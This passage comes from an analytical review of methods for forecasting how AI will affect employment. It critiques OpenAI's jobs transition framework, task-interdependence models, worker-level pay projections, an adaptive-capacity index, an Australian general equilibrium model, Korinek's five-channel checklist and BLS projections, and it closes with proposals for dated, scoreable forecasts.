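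Nobody has reliable elasticities for hundreds of occupations, especially for price cuts this large. The assumed shape of the demand curve can also change the answer. A common shortcut, used in the translation bureau example, multiplies the elasticity by the fall in price. With an elasticity of 2, it gives 36 per cent more sales and 5 per cent fewer jobs, whereas the formula gave 4 per cent more jobs. The two methods give similar results for small price changes, but a new technology may bring prices that customers have never seen.

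### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, combines exposure with demand and the need for a human worker. It covers 921 American occupations and takes exposure from the 2023 scores. Richmond used the company's model GPT-5.4 to judge whether each occupation needs a person because of law or accountability, because the service depends on trust or care, or because the work is physical. Court reporters, for example, rank among the most exposed occupations, but in most jurisdictions a person must certify the transcript. Richmond also used the model to estimate how much more customers would buy over two or three years if the price fell by 10 per cent.

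These measures sort the occupations into four groups:

| Group | What puts an occupation there | Share of jobs | Exposed share of work | Share of work both exposed and seen in ChatGPT use | Rise in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 0.3 points |
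| Grow with AI | High exposure, enough extra demand | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | No clear direction | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |

Richmond presents the ChatGPT figures as support for the framework, because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group as in the group facing the least pressure. But use mostly follows exposure. In every group, ChatGPT use covers between 22 and 31 per cent of the exposed work, and the share is highest in the group that Richmond expects to grow. The figures are therefore a weak test of the two new measures. The rise in unemployment does not distinguish the exposed groups either, since it was the same in all three.

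The demand estimates are the weakest part, as Richmond acknowledges. They come from a language model's general knowledge, not sales data. Richmond's chart of them runs only up to 1.8, so if labour were 60 per cent of the cost everywhere, almost no occupation would gain jobs in the example above. The number of jobs in the "grow with AI" group therefore depends heavily on the assumed labour share of costs.

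OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it sells the technology and benefits if people believe that most jobs will survive it. It filed its own summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), under "Global Affairs". Richmond also promises more detail on the method in a later appendix. Even so, the report puts 18 per cent of jobs at high risk, warns that another 24 per cent are in occupations that may shrink even though they still need people, and recommends early-warning systems for the first group. Researchers could test the grouping by repeating it with other companies' models and, where they exist, with measured elasticities.

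### Tasks that depend on one another

All five sources behind the BLS categories treat an occupation's tasks as independent, so that automating one has no effect on the others. In many jobs, a mistake in one task spoils the rest. A report with excellent analysis and the wrong figures is useless. Imas describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that builds this in by multiplying the quality of the tasks:

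output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In the multiplying model, output is the product of the qualities of the tasks, and the quality of a task that a person does is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a worker spends ten hours on each of four tasks and does each at a quality of 1, so that output is 1. A machine then takes over one task, also at a quality of 1. The worker now has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 1.33³ = 2.37. If the tasks were independent, saving a quarter of the worker's time would raise output by only a third. In the multiplying model, output rises even if the machine does its task worse than the worker did, as long as its quality is above 0.42.

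Automating part of a job can therefore make the worker more valuable and raise their pay, until the machine can do the whole job. Imas adds that firms have the most reason to automate a job's last task. If automating a task costs $10 million, the firm must still pay the worker when 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the whole wage when that task is the only one left. A reader of the article pointed out that pay in such a job could rise for years before the job disappeared almost overnight, which a forecaster extending past trends would not see coming.

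Imas concludes that truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, are in more danger than management consultants, although consultants have much higher exposure scores. This usefully corrects the scores, but it depends on how one counts tasks, since a job description can list driving as one task or as ten. The model probably also overstates the gains from having more time, since a contract may be no better after a lawyer reads it for 13 hours than after ten. Imas supports the idea mainly with examples, such as radiologists, who still have jobs although American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for their field.

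### Workers with the same job title

Two people in the same exposed occupation can fare very differently if they are good at different parts of it. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project pay for individual workers on this basis. In their model:

log of pay = a level for the occupation + sum of (share of time on each task × the worker's skill at it)

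When a machine takes over a task, its share of the worker's time falls to zero and the other shares rise in proportion. Here is an invented example with two clerks:

| Task | Share of time before | Share of time after | First clerk's skill | Second clerk's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing records | 0.40 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dealing with customers | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

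The first clerk's weighted skill falls from 0.36 to 0.20, lowering pay by about 15 per cent. The second clerk's rises from 0.32 to 0.40, raising pay by about 8 per cent. Both clerks would have the same exposure score.

Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 kinds and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each. Nobody records workers' skills at all these tasks, so they inferred them from pay and job changes in an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. If someone has worked both as a software engineer and as an economist, for example, the difference in pay gives some indication of how well they write. Freund and Mann then assumed that language models would automate the share of each kind of task that the 2023 study rated as fully automatable.

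In their projection, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average and those in highly exposed occupations lose, but outcomes vary widely within occupations. Social skills and skilled manual work become more valuable, while analytical skills become less valuable. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners because analytical skills are most common among the highest earners.

Freund and Mann checked the model by using it to compare the years before and after 2000. It reproduced the rise in pay for social skills that other economists had measured. This is encouraging, but the effect was already known.

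The projected losers also changed between versions. Freund and Mann (2025), an earlier version with the same title, projected that people who left highly exposed jobs would lose, while many who stayed would gain. That version assumed full automation of record processing and ignored effects on the prices of what each occupation produces. In the 2026 version, the largest gains and the largest losses both go to people who stay. The losers stay because pay also falls in the occupations they would most likely move to. Someone advising an office worker on whether to leave would therefore reach different conclusions from the two versions.

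The skill estimates come from people who are now in their sixties. Freund and Mann also assume that skills never change, so nobody in the model retrains. The projection can show that some clerks will gain and others will lose, but an employment office would need to know each clerk's skills to tell which.

### The ability to recover

Forecasters can also estimate how badly a worker would fare after losing a job. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well placed workers are to find comparable work. The index is based on characteristics that matter when people change jobs, and it covers 356 occupations and 95.9 per cent of the American workforce.

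Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, have high exposure and low capacity, and most of them do clerical or administrative work. A retraining programme that chose people by exposure alone would therefore spend most of its money on workers who are relatively likely to manage without it.

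Evidence from Sweden supports this approach, since the lowest-paid workers in declining occupations lost much more than the average. But the American study of patents found that the best-paid workers lost most when a technology changed the skills their jobs required. Workers like these may find another job easily but never earn as much again.

The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same value, although an older secretary in a small town and a young one in a large city have very different prospects. It is a relative measure, so above-median capacity means only that a worker is better placed than most others. Workers who could easily have moved when one occupation was shrinking may struggle when AI affects all the alternatives too. Economists could test the index by checking whether people in low-capacity occupations lost more after past layoffs.

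### The whole economy and income from capital

Economists use general equilibrium models to allow for many occupations changing at once. In these models, prices, wages and jobs adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Lennox and Dixon built one for Australia, with 45 industries and 97 occupations, in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (2026). Firms in the model do each task in the cheapest way, using a worker alone, a worker with AI, or machines and AI without a worker. Industries buy from one another, so the model includes losses and gains at suppliers.

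Lennox and Dixon used separate scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, for tasks that AI could help with and tasks it could take over. In their main simulation, workers end up using AI for 46.7 per cent of tasks, and machines take over 9.1 per cent. After roughly 20 years, GDP is 29.8 per cent higher than it would have been without generative AI.

The way people work changes far more than the jobs they hold. Firms change how they do about two-thirds of all current work, but the net movement between broad occupational groups is small for a workforce of 17.3 million:

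| Occupational group | Net change in workers |
|---|---|
| Technicians and trades workers | +124,000 |
| Machinery operators and drivers | +75,000 |
| Labourers | +52,000 |
| Managers | +42,000 |
| Community and personal service workers | −4,000 |
| Sales workers | −23,000 |
| Professionals | −78,000 |
| Clerical and administrative workers | −187,000 |

Results for individual occupations range from a 22 per cent loss in less skilled office work to a 13 per cent gain in manual work. Real pay rises in nearly every occupation but falls slightly for keyboard operators.

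The model also includes income from capital, which the other methods leave out. Labour's share of GDP falls from 60.0 to 52.4 per cent. Leaving aside changes in relative prices, total pay would rise by about 13 per cent and income from capital by about 54 per cent. Part of the extra capital income only replaces worn-out equipment. Household consumption rises by 16.2 per cent, much less than GDP, because the economy has to invest more. Lennox and Dixon suggest that the shift towards capital may matter more for inequality than the changes in relative pay. But their model has a single household that receives all the income, so it can't show how much someone with no savings would miss out on.

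The model also leaves out unemployment, new kinds of task, and legal limits on using AI. Because total employment is fixed and every displaced clerk eventually finds another job, it doesn't count the losses people suffer while looking for work.

The size of the results depends on two things that nobody has measured well. The first is how often AI makes a task far more productive. When Lennox and Dixon varied this, the GDP gain more than doubled from the lowest setting to the highest, but the ranking of occupations barely changed. The second is how much the tasks AI can help with overlap with the tasks it can take over. Varying this also changed which occupations lost most. Across all their simulations, the GDP gain ranged from 18.3 to 45.9 per cent.

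Lennox and Dixon also acknowledge that nobody has systematically checked the exposure scores against actual adoption. One result that depends on the scores is a fall in the number of delivery drivers, though that occupation has been growing strongly.

### Assessing one innovation at a time

A company introducing a particular product can make a much more specific estimate than a government trying to assess all of AI. Korinek (2022), in *How innovation affects labor markets*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, sets out a checklist of five channels:

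| Channel | What to work out |
|---|---|
| Direct | How much labour of each kind the firm needs to produce the same output |
| Demand | How much more the firm sells if it cuts its price or improves its product |
| Vertical | How the firm's suppliers change their own hiring |
| Horizontal | What competitors lose, and what makers of complementary products gain |
| Reallocation | How far pay must fall before other employers take on the redundant workers, or rise to attract scarce ones |

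The direct effect is the easiest to measure and the only one that resembles an exposure score. The horizontal channel can also matter a great deal. Korinek cites studies finding that firms that adopted industrial robots gained jobs while their competitors lost them, so surveying only the adopting firms would make it look as if robots create jobs.

Korinek applies the checklist to a fast-food chain that introduces a robot, which replaces 10 per cent of the unskilled staff and requires extra engineers. With all five channels counted, unskilled workers' total pay falls by more than $200 million, and skilled workers' pay rises by more than $100 million. The checklist estimates changes in income, which most of the other methods do not.

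Much of the data comes from the company's own accounts, so outsiders need its cooperation, and a company has little reason to publish an estimate that its product will lower pay. The method also examines one change and assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same. If thousands of firms introduce AI in the same few years, the assessors at each firm could assume that other firms will hire the people theirs makes redundant. Korinek's model assumes that pay adjusts until everyone has work, so the loss appears as lower wages and never as unemployment. Because such forecasts are always uncertain, Korinek suggests giving possible losses to workers more weight than possible gains when the aim is to avoid harming them.

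### How BLS includes AI

BLS staff research individual technologies and change the projections only when they find convincing evidence. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes two earlier decisions. In the early 2000s, when digital cameras were replacing film, BLS projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014. It fell by 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, staff decided not to adjust the projections for truck drivers to allow for driverless trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. Caution served BLS well for truck drivers, but it projected only about a third of the decline in photographic process workers.

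For the 2023–33 projections, staff used what they knew in June 2024 to judge how AI would affect particular occupations:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Demand for software and AI systems outweighs faster coding |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | An ageing population, and older clients who rarely use automated advice |
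| Lawyers | +5.2% | Continued demand, and a need for people to check AI's work |
| All occupations | +4.0% | |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | AI estimates damage from photographs |
| Car damage appraisers | −9.2% | The same software assesses vehicles |

These judgements take account of demand and the need for people, as OpenAI's framework does, and they come with reasons that readers can dispute. Some of the reasons may become outdated. The argument about lawyers, for instance, relies partly on mistakes that language models made in 2024.

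According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now considers AI agents and image and video generation as well as language models. In the 2025–35 edition, BLS also counts jobs that AI creates at suppliers. It expects employment in computing infrastructure and data processing to grow by 25.1 per cent, or 120,400 jobs, and AI's need for electricity to help utilities grow.

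BLS's projections have changed very little. In the 2024–34 edition, BLS expected office and administrative jobs to fall by 3.9 per cent, and a year later it expected 4.0 per cent. These forecasts may turn out to be right, but BLS adjusts its projections only when the evidence is convincing, so they could stay almost the same even while AI was improving quickly.

### Dates, ranges and forecasts that can fail

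Researchers can make exposure scores more useful by stating which AI systems the scores describe and rescoring occupations as AI improves. BLS already publishes the year of each source behind its categories. However, the model that does the rating usually changes too, which can itself change the scores. Suppose an old rater gave an occupation 0.3 in 2023 and a new one gives it 0.6 in 2026. If the new rater would have given the AI of 2023 a score of 0.4, only 0.2 of the 0.3 increase comes from better AI. Researchers should therefore have the new rater score both the old and the new technology.

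Ranges would also help. BLS publishes a single figure for each occupation and advises readers to concentrate on the direction and relative size of changes. It could add a second set of projections that assumes faster progress in AI, much as the German researchers compared two versions of the economy. BLS objects that any such adjustment would be highly speculative, and newspapers might report the more alarming projections without their conditions, as they did with the 47 per cent. A clearly labelled scenario still seems better than giving planners only projections in which AI progresses no faster than past technology.

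Finally, a forecast has to be capable of being wrong. Richmond and OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* both stress that their categories are not forecasts, which is honest but makes them hard to test. A testable forecast would give an occupation, an outcome, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give an 80 per cent chance that the United States will have fewer customer service representatives in May 2028 than in May 2025. A simple way to score this is:

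penalty = (probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the number will fall, the penalty is 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it doesn't. Averaging these penalties over many occupations would show whether one forecaster was better than another, or better than someone who just extended past trends.

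Journalists have tried a looser version of this test. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, the fall was 1.6 per cent. One year is a short test, and some of these occupations may have been shrinking before AI arrived. Excluding medical secretaries also makes the list look more accurate than it was, because BLS had included them.
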